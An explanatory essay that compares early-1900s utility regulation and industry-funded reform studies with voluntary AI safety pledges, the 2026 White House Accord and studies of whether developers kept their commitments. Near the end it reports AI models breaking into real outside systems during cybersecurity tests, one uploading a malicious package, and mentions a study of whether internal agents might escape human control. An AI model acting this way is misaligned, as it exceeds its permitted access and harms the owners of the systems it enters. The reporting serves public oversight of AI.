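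In 1897 the Chicago streetcar magnate Charles Yerkes tried to get out of this system. According to the Mises Institute, he had bills introduced in Illinois to extend his franchises by fifty years and move control from the city council to a state commission. Yerkes had a reputation for bribery, and the bills failed.

Samuel Insull, the president of Chicago Edison, offered the public more in return. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech* reprints the core of his address to the electrical industry on June 7, 1898. Insull argued that competition frightened investors, which made capital expensive. Giving one company exclusive control of a territory would make investment safer and lower the interest it paid, and customers would pay less as a result. To protect those customers, a public body should fix rates at "cost plus a reasonable profit". The speech shocked most of the utility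 executives who heard it. McDonald's *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (1958) portrays him sympathetically as a realist who fought hard for public control.

In 1905 the National Civic Federation began a study of public and private ownership in the United States and Britain. Its members included utility executives, union leaders and supporters of municipal ownership. *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure*, a draft paper by McGuire and Granovetter (1999), reconstructs the study from the federation's private correspondence. McGuire and Granovetter found no direct evidence that Insull or his colleagues started the study, but a good deal of evidence that the industry influenced it once it began.

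Ralph Easley publicly promised the whole truth but privately described the study as a way to prevent socialism. One of the supposedly impartial members had been a vice president of New York Edison. A gas company executive hired the expert staff and set their pay. The city-owned plants gave the investigators detailed accounts, but the private companies refused to open their books. Private utilities, their executives and their suppliers paid almost all the $150,000 cost, and Easley had his fundraiser tell them they were financing the case against municipal ownership. In 1907 the press learned of one utility investor's $15,000 contribution. August Belmont, the federation's president, admitted that most of the money had come from utility companies and resigned that December.

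Even so, the industry did not get the report it had paid for. All 21 members agreed that free competition between utilities had failed, and 19 favored regulated monopoly, under either public or private ownership. Twenty thought cities should be allowed to borrow money to take over a private company. The members could not agree on which kind of ownership worked better, so each side wrote its own conclusion, and early reviewers called the result inconclusive. The federation then held dinners for leading citizens in several cities, where speakers presented the report as an endorsement of state regulation, although the members had not chosen between state and city regulation.

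The economist John R. Commons, the study's secretary, drew on it to draft Wisconsin's 1907 law, which put utilities under the state's Railroad Commission. The federation promoted that law as a model for other states, and about thirty had commissions by 1915. Utility companies received territories without competitors, franchises without fixed end dates and rates that would cover a return on their capital. Unions could gain too, since a company could pass higher wages on to its customers. Easley wrote in 1913 that 25 years earlier "we would have regarded this as a species of socialism".

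Early commission rulings favored private companies. Wisconsin barred new city-owned systems wherever a private company already operated. Its commission granted rate increases to 50 of the 52 private companies that applied, according to a 1914 study that McGuire and Granovetter cite. New York's commission prohibited direct competition and stopped a city-owned system from expanding beyond the city limits. Municipal ownership also lost momentum because the Panic of 1907 raised interest rates and made it hard for small cities to borrow.

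The economist Gregg Jarrell reported in 1978 that electricity prices fell more slowly in states that adopted regulation early. Utilities could have captured their regulators, or investors could have needed the higher prices to be persuaded to build. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, distinguished the two explanations by what each predicts about investment. If commissions protected investors from corrupt city councils, companies should have built more generating capacity. Commissions that protected monopolies should instead have led companies to build less and sell less electricity at higher prices.

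The study used census figures for each state every five years from 1902 to 1937 and controlled for urban population, manufacturing growth, and how much capacity a state had and used. Private capacity in states without a commission grew by about 120 percent every five years on average. When the study also controlled for fixed differences between states, growth was about 46 percentage points lower under state regulation. That estimate is of borderline statistical significance, and the effect was close to zero without the additional control. The slowdown was greatest in states whose cities were growing fastest. Output growth also slowed, which counts against the more innocent explanation that larger, connected systems needed fewer spare generators.

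Lyon and Wilson calculate that the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more private capacity in 1937 without a commission. Because this figure compounds an uncertain estimate over decades, it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. It is also weak evidence of why legislators wanted commissions. Knittel's *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation* (2006) found that states with capacity shortages and few electrified homes were more likely to adopt them, which suggests that household customers had some influence. Strong industrial and coal interests also made adoption more likely. Knowledge Problem's *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation* summarizes John Neufeld's related argument that commissions may have been a way out of municipal corruption that benefited both sides. Legislators could have hoped that commissions would increase investment,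 even though they got less of it.

### Rockefeller money and the New York bureau

The utility study was an extreme case of funders influencing research, since the companies under investigation funded it. Municipal research bureaus had a milder version of the problem. Hays lists their donors, including Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller in New York, an investment banker in Philadelphia and the head of the National Cash Register Company in Dayton. He thought the bureaus mattered most in large cities, where reformers had trouble changing the charter and needed another source of influence.

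The New York Bureau of Municipal Research made its name by publishing its findings, such as those about Manhattan's borough president. When its board gave up publicity work for Rockefeller money in 1914, the bureau lost much of its power. It could still study budgets and train officials, but it was less able to embarrass anyone with its findings.

The condition may have had a respectable reason, since officials are more likely to open their books to researchers who do not publish pamphlets about them. William Allen, who resigned over it, was also a bitter witness. The bureau's earlier work shows that it could do aggressive research while funded by rich donors, at least when the target was a Tammany politician the donors were happy to see exposed. But the 1914 condition changed what the bureau could do with its findings, even if no one ever asked it to alter them.

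### Can a rule serve its sponsors and still bind them?

Business-backed reform can serve the public. Large employers wanted accident compensation laws, and employers as a group still paid out far more under them. Troesken's *Why Regulate Utilities?* uses the Chicago gas industry to argue more generally that producers' support for a law does not necessarily make it bad for the public.

Utility regulation offered a similar exchange, in which the company got a monopoly and the customer got controlled prices. The monopoly was easier to enforce, because the commission only had to keep competitors out. To set fair rates, it had to work out, year after year, what the company's property was worth and how much profit was reasonable. The company could hire better lawyers and accountants than the commission could, and Jarrell found that regulated utilities carried unusually high values for their property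 on their books. Injured workers had a strong reason to claim payments that the law had already fixed, but a household that paid slightly too much for electricity had little reason to hire an accountant to challenge the rate.

The laws also weakened the threat that had made companies willing to accept regulation. Before 1907, a city that disliked its electric company could try to build its own plant, and the federation's investigators had seen competition from city-owned plants improve private companies in Britain. After that, a Wisconsin city with a private company could no longer build a competing plant, so its customers had little leverage if the commission let rates rise too far.

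## What do today's AI safety coalitions ask of their members?

State utility commissions could set a company's rates by law, even if they often set them in the company's favor. No AI safety coalition has that kind of power. All are voluntary, and none can fine a company for breaking its promises. They differ in who belongs, how much members have promised, and whether anyone outside a company examines its models. The table lists the main ones in the order they began.

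| Coalition or pledge | Who joined | Who pays | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Companies, universities and non-profits | Companies and foundations | Nobody |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | No joint budget | Testers that each company chooses |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 4 developers, joined by Amazon and Meta in 2024 | Member companies | Nobody |
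| AI Safety Institute Consortium, 2024 | More than 200 organizations | Members cover their own costs | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | No joint budget | Nobody, though companies publish their plans |
| Government testing agreements, from 2024 | 5 developers by May 2026 | Federal government | CAISI |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers that volunteer | Federal government | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days |
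| The Accord, 2026 | 6 companies | Each company pays its own auditor | Company staff, the auditor and the company's board |

### Two industry associations

Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. It resembles the National Civic Federation more than any later AI coalition does, because many of its members come from outside industry, including universities and human rights groups. The founders promised non-company members half the seats on the board. Members endorse general principles, such as opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights, and help write guidance on subjects like labeling AI-generated video. Companies do not have to follow the guidance, and the Partnership does not inspect their products.

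Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership in October 2020. It wrote that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had seen no sign the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult outside groups systematically. By then Access Now favored an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, a technology some member companies had sold. The resignation is the nearest AI parallel to the mine workers' break with the National Civic Federation in 1911. Access Now had even less leverage than the miners because it could not call a strike, and its departure removed a critic from the partnership but otherwise had little effect on the companies.

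Only companies that develop frontier models can join the Frontier Model Forum, so it has no such critics among its members. Members fund it themselves and are supposed to show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work, such as technical reports on how to test models for dangerous capabilities. In 2023 they and several philanthropists set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, a small sum for companies of their size.

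The forum's most practical achievement may be a 2025 agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses in frontier models. A company that discovers a new way to trick a model into giving dangerous help can warn its competitors, and each has a selfish reason to take part. Individual companies also cooperate with each other. OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But the forum cannot order a member to delay a model, and there is no public sign that it has ever disciplined a member.

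### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments at the White House in July 2023. The seven companies promised to have both employees and outsiders test new models before release, to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The Associated Press noted at the time, in *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023), that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

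The second group, that September, was Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted that they, too, would face no punishment for failing to follow through. Apple signed in 2024.

The companies' promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, which exempted everything they were then selling. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations covered much the same issues. Congress had passed no such rules by late 2026, so the commitments arguably still apply on their own terms, although the president who obtained them has left office.

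The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more international and more specific. The original 16 signers included Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, along with the leading American developers. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

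That is the most demanding promise in any of these documents, because keeping it could mean abandoning a model after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them, so a developer could keep its promise by setting thresholds it never expects to reach. A company may also withhold commercially sensitive details. Several signers published their frameworks late or not at all, a compliance problem discussed below.

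### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US government became more directly involved in 2024. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the agency that, as the National Bureau of Standards, tried for decades to standardize fire hose couplings. That February, the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to help it write guidelines on subjects such as testing models and labeling AI-generated content.

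Each member signed a cooperative research agreement. Under federal law, a government laboratory can contribute staff and facilities to such a project but cannot pay its private partners, so members covered their own costs. In return, they could influence the guidelines, but they did not have to follow them, so joining the consortium committed a developer to much less than signing the Seoul document.

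The terms of the research agreement changed soon after Donald Trump returned to office. In March 2025, Wired reported that a new version sent to members no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills the institute wanted from them, and added a new priority, reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped language about tools for tracing the origin of content, and one working group was to develop tests that would expand America's global position in AI. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

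The 2025 change shows the risk of relying on a government host. A new administration rewrote the agreement, and members could sign it or leave. They had not voted to stop working on safety or fairness. The consortium had no statute to protect its original purpose the way New York's civil service rules had protected jobs from Tammany.

Model testing survived the change better. In October 2024, the US government's *National Security Memorandum on AI* made the institute the main federal contact for voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let it examine major models before and after release. The Trump administration kept this work but focused it on national security, and the *2025 AI Action Plan* gave CAISI a leading role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. The agreements in May 2026 added Google, Microsoft and xAI.

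Testing by CAISI is a more serious check than anything in the earlier pledges because the testers are public employees. But they can only advise, so a developer that dislikes the findings can release its model anyway or stop submitting models for testing.

### Thirty days before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, that set up a broader system of early access. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* explains that companies can give the government their frontier models for 30 days before public release, so that officials have time to find and deal with cybersecurity threats. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

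The shorter period helped developers, because a company could lose its lead over competitors during a three-month wait, but it gave testers a third of the time. Even the 30 days are optional, and the order also aims to reduce AI regulation that the administration considers burdensome, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls the order a full circle, because Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The comparison is a little generous to the new order, which depends on companies volunteering, whereas Biden's required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

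According to Goryachev's personal blog, officials finished the testing framework by early August, with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI taking part. He adds that the companies gained protection for their intellectual property and a say in which models the framework would cover, which would mean they helped decide when their own models needed testing.

### What the Accord's signers agreed to

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", came less than four months later. The text is under 400 words and has only four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the Accord is not limited to future systems that outperform people.

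The signers wrote that companies training and deploying frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
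2. An internal team, with the authority to do its job, checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

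Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text, but describes the layers as things companies "must" do. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, keeps the weaker "should". The difference matters because "should" expresses an opinion about what companies ought to do. The last lines of the accord are firmer, declaring that the signers' companies are committed to these steps whether or not a law ever requires them, and that it may make sense to codify the steps over time. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve.

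Recent incidents prompted the hacking clause. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organizations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The clause gives the first layer at least one concrete aim, but the Accord does not explain how a company should prevent or respond to such incidents.

An auditor under the Accord assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are meant to do, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed could pass. Underwriters Laboratories, by contrast, tested sprinklers against a published standard that applied to every manufacturer, and it refused its label to those that failed. Under the Accord, an auditor who finds a serious problem reports it to the company's board. None of the four layers requires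 the company to publish the report, send it to the government or postpone a model's release.

Meta has operated under a similar structure with much stronger enforcement. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, paid a $5 billion penalty over privacy violations and accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission. The order required internal compliance officers, an independent outside assessor and an independent privacy committee of the board. The commission had to approve the assessor, received the assessments and could go back to court if the company broke the order. The Accord has similar layers of oversight, but the commission has no role in it.

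### Who wrote the Accord, and who signed

The resemblance to Meta's privacy order may not be a coincidence, because Mark Zuckerberg drafted the Accord. He came up with the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), though Trump presented it as something close to a constitution for the industry. Zuckerberg discussed the idea with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch on September 29. Politico's sources confirmed the account, and two said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

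Trump signed it alongside Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. This group covers the leading American developers reasonably well. No union, consumer group, university or insurer signed, so no member except perhaps the government has interests opposed to the companies' own.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the lunch, but neither company signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon are two of the largest companies selling access to AI models. Their not signing is hard to interpret as a general objection to voluntary pledges, because both had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, and Microsoft had agreed to CAISI testing only four months earlier. No foreign developer signed either, which makes the Accord narrower than the Seoul commitments.

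### The task force and its first deadlines

The Accord set no dates or penalties and named nobody to enforce it. On the day it was signed, Trump talked about a board of about ten people to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A few days later he announced a government task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted a charter in October.

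On December 3 Clayton and other officials met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

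These dates improve on the September text because a reporter can check on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. The auditor's later work is much harder to check. The companies have set no date for finishing an audit, and each will hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due. The board meeting is only an aim. As of December 6, none of the deadlines had arrived, so there was no record of companies meeting or missing them.

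The task force could eventually become the enforcer that the Accord lacks. It includes people with considerable power over the companies, such as Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. So far it has used persuasion, and the companies' commitments remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the pact as "nonbinding". A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and the displeasure of a president whose goodwill is valuable to it. Those consequences may be substantial under Trump, but they depend on how he feels about the company and could disappear when he leaves office.

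### The case for self-policing

Trump's main argument is that outsiders would struggle to supervise AI because the models are so complex. He told reporters that it is hard to send someone in to examine them. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI, and he promised never to stifle a technology in which he believes America is far ahead of China.

Speaker Johnson made a related point about Congress. He said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's earlier legislative proposals and that agreement on new ones was "elusive" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If Congress cannot pass a law, a voluntary audit is better than none. But this argument is weaker because the president, as Duball notes, still opposes federal legislation.

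Zuckerberg emphasized that he wanted Americans and the companies' customers to have confidence that AI "works in the way that we intend", and he described the Accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The signers disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is, so a stricter text might have lost several signatures. Amodei is the best-known advocate of slowing down development, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, celebrated the Accord as companies "accepting responsibility".

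The National Civic Federation's experience offers some support for starting small. Its draft compensation law covered only hazardous industries, and states later expanded such laws. The Accord's four layers would be fairly easy to turn into a statute. The signers have conceded in writing that Congress might reasonably do so, which will make it a little harder for them to argue later that outside audits are impossible.

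Amodei was more guarded than his fellow signers. He called the Accord a start, but said the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion".

### The case against it

Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, rejected the approach altogether. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers when companies make unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents, and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Both comments appear in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

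The same report points out that companies were already taking some of the steps in the Accord or had promised them before. This is a serious weakness if the Accord is meant to constrain companies. The promise of outside testing dates to 2023, and CAISI was already examining models from four of the six signers. The board committee and the hired auditor may be new for some companies, but hiring an auditor costs little compared with delaying a profitable model, which the Accord never requires.

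The checkers' independence is also in doubt. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Merrill's laboratory took manufacturers' fees too, but the fire insurers that backed it lost money if it approved bad equipment. No insurer backs the AI auditors in the same way. The board committee has a similar problem at Meta because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board. An independent director could still ask awkward questions but would have trouble winning a dispute with him.

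Critics can raise the same doubt about the government's side of the arrangement. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies gave some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave it a combined $25 million. The officials judging the companies' compliance work for the president who received this support, though that does not prove that the task force will go easy on anyone. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before the signing, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

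Perhaps the most damaging evidence came from inside OpenAI, one of the signatories. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to company emails that the newspaper had seen, executives pushed for faster testing and the appropriate security checks did not take place. OpenAI already had employees who noticed the problem, which is the job of the Accord's second layer, but they lacked the power to stop the company. Under the Accord, each company decides how much power its internal team will have.

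## Have AI developers kept their voluntary promises?

The Accord's first deadlines fall at the end of December 2026, so it is too early to judge its signers by it. Researchers have checked older pledges, scoring companies on the White House commitments of 2023 and counting the safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit of 2024. Developers mostly kept the promises that required little of them or also helped their business. They did worse on promises that could have delayed a model, and by mid-2026 four leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause.

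### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signers on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text of the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

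OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The table shows the results for each commitment.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
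| Public reporting on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Testing by insiders and outsiders | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

Some of the higher scores were easy to earn. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, and most of those eight got full marks for labeling such content because they had none to label. The other eight still averaged 84 percent, which is a real success. Every company got a point for reporting what its models could do, which a company selling a model would do anyway. All 16 also got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the government's AI Safety Institute Consortium, which required very little of them.

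Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. The study gives two averages for this, apparently because it gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Companies have a fair excuse, since publishing the details of a security system can help a thief. That excuse does not apply to rewards for reporting flaws, because outsiders will only report flaws for a reward if they know the reward exists.

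Only half the companies showed that outsiders had tested their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources, which is close to what the Accord's second layer now calls for.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other companies. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes technical advice, but its members were also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents. The companies that signed in July 2023 similarly outscored those that joined that September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. U.S. Steel's support for compensation laws raises the same problem, because the company already had its own compensation plan.

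The method can miss compliance because companies had promised to publish only some of this information. It can also give too much credit, as when Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores can't show what a company would have done without the pledge, so a high score doesn't prove that the pledge constrained the company.

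### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025.

By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signers had published a safety policy, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including the three Chinese signers, as having failed to honor the commitment. Some of the 12 were late, including xAI, which had only a draft at the time of the Paris summit and finished its framework that August.

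Sixty percent of the signers eventually kept their promise, including all the leading American developers. The fire chiefs had less success with hose couplings, but replacing a city's hydrants takes much longer than writing a framework.

A published framework is only useful if it commits the company to something. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

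These standards are demanding for a young industry, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies could therefore do much better without inventing new practices.

The wording of the frameworks may matter more than the scores. Many companies say they "may consider" pausing, or will act "as appropriate", and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" that have no measurable definition. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often cannot tell from these documents whether a company has kept its commitments. The study examined only what companies wrote, so a company with a vague framework could still be careful in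 practice, and one with a good framework could ignore it.

### The 2026 ratings

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI, publishes the broadest regular ratings of AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts relied on public evidence and a company survey up to June 3, 2026.

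eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, scoring 2.66 out of 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. The companies scored lowest on "existential safety", meaning plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe humanity could not recover from. The highest grade there was a D+, according to the Future of Life Institute's table.

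According to the index, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not published full frameworks more than a year after the Seoul commitments' deadline.

The panel graded companies against its own idea of good practice, not against their promises, and DeepSeek had never signed the Seoul commitments. The institute keeps individual panelists' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. Several panelists are prominent critics of the industry. Their judgment that existing safety plans are inadequate may be right, but a panel of company engineers would probably have given higher marks. The ranking seems more reliable than the letter grades. Its top three companies are also the top three in the White House study, in a different order, although that study used another method and older evidence.

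The experts did praise OpenAI's outside testing and its regular reports on malicious use, Google DeepMind's watermarking, and Anthropic's publication of the instructions that govern its models. Meta's rewards for reporting flaws now cover catastrophic risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests the companies were preparing for the law at least as much as honoring their pledges.

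### Promises to pause

The Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models could cost a company far more than publishing a framework. Some developers had made similar promises in their own policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarized the index's most worrying finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

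OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. Anthropic changed its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, and the index urged it to reverse that change. One panelist, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

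The companies reasonably argue that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful competitors may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. The states had the same problem with white phosphorus matches until Congress taxed the matches nationwide. The AI companies had no such law, so they made their promises more flexible.

However, a pause that depends on what competitors do achieves little if every competitor has the same escape clause. Each company can point to the others to justify not pausing, so Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry. They also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without publishing a record of the changes or the reasons for them, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

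Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually moved away from earlier bans on military uses of their models and began seeking defense partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute. The bans were the companies' own rules, not part of the White House or Seoul pledges, but the changes show how easily a company can rewrite a policy that nobody else enforces.

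### The break-ins of summer 2026

Anthropic gave the fullest public account of the 2026 hacking incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, it disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

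Anthropic blamed both the configuration error and the models' behavior. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. British government testers reported a separate incident.

Other companies had similar failures. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed an incident during its own tests, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. OpenAI's best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR has published a brief independent investigation of how the agents in that incident behaved, reasoned and worked together.

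It is not clear that any of these incidents broke a specific promise. In 2023, companies committed to testing whether their models could hack, and some of the break-ins happened during such tests. None of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from the commitments covers keeping a test contained. The case against OpenAI is stronger, because its executives reportedly ignored internal warnings months earlier. But even OpenAI mainly failed to exercise ordinary caution, which no pledge had spelled out.

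The companies disclosed or confirmed what had happened, and Anthropic's disclosures included conclusions that made its own models look bad. But the most damaging fact about OpenAI, that warnings had been ignored, came from leaked emails.

Companies mostly chose the consequences themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. The delay could be costly, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Delaying a share sale also does not slow model development.

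Anthropic's August risk report covered at least one unreleased model, referred to as "Model 2". But not releasing a model is weak evidence of restraint. A company may hold a model back because it is too expensive to run or because a better one is coming, and its own researchers can keep using it.

The government does not seem to have penalized the companies whose models broke into other people's systems. Basu described the Accord as Washington's response to the safety failures, and his account mentions no fine, order or lawsuit. The companies were invited to the White House to sign a pledge to police themselves. A legal response to the break-ins could still come, since Massachusetts took about two years after the Grover factory explosion of 1905 to make boiler rules compulsory.

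### What METR found at Anthropic

Some companies have let outsiders look much more closely than their pledges required. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape human control. METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, without payment. Anthropic gave METR 212 benchmark scores, an interview with a staff member and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the evaluation, but METR signed off on the final text.

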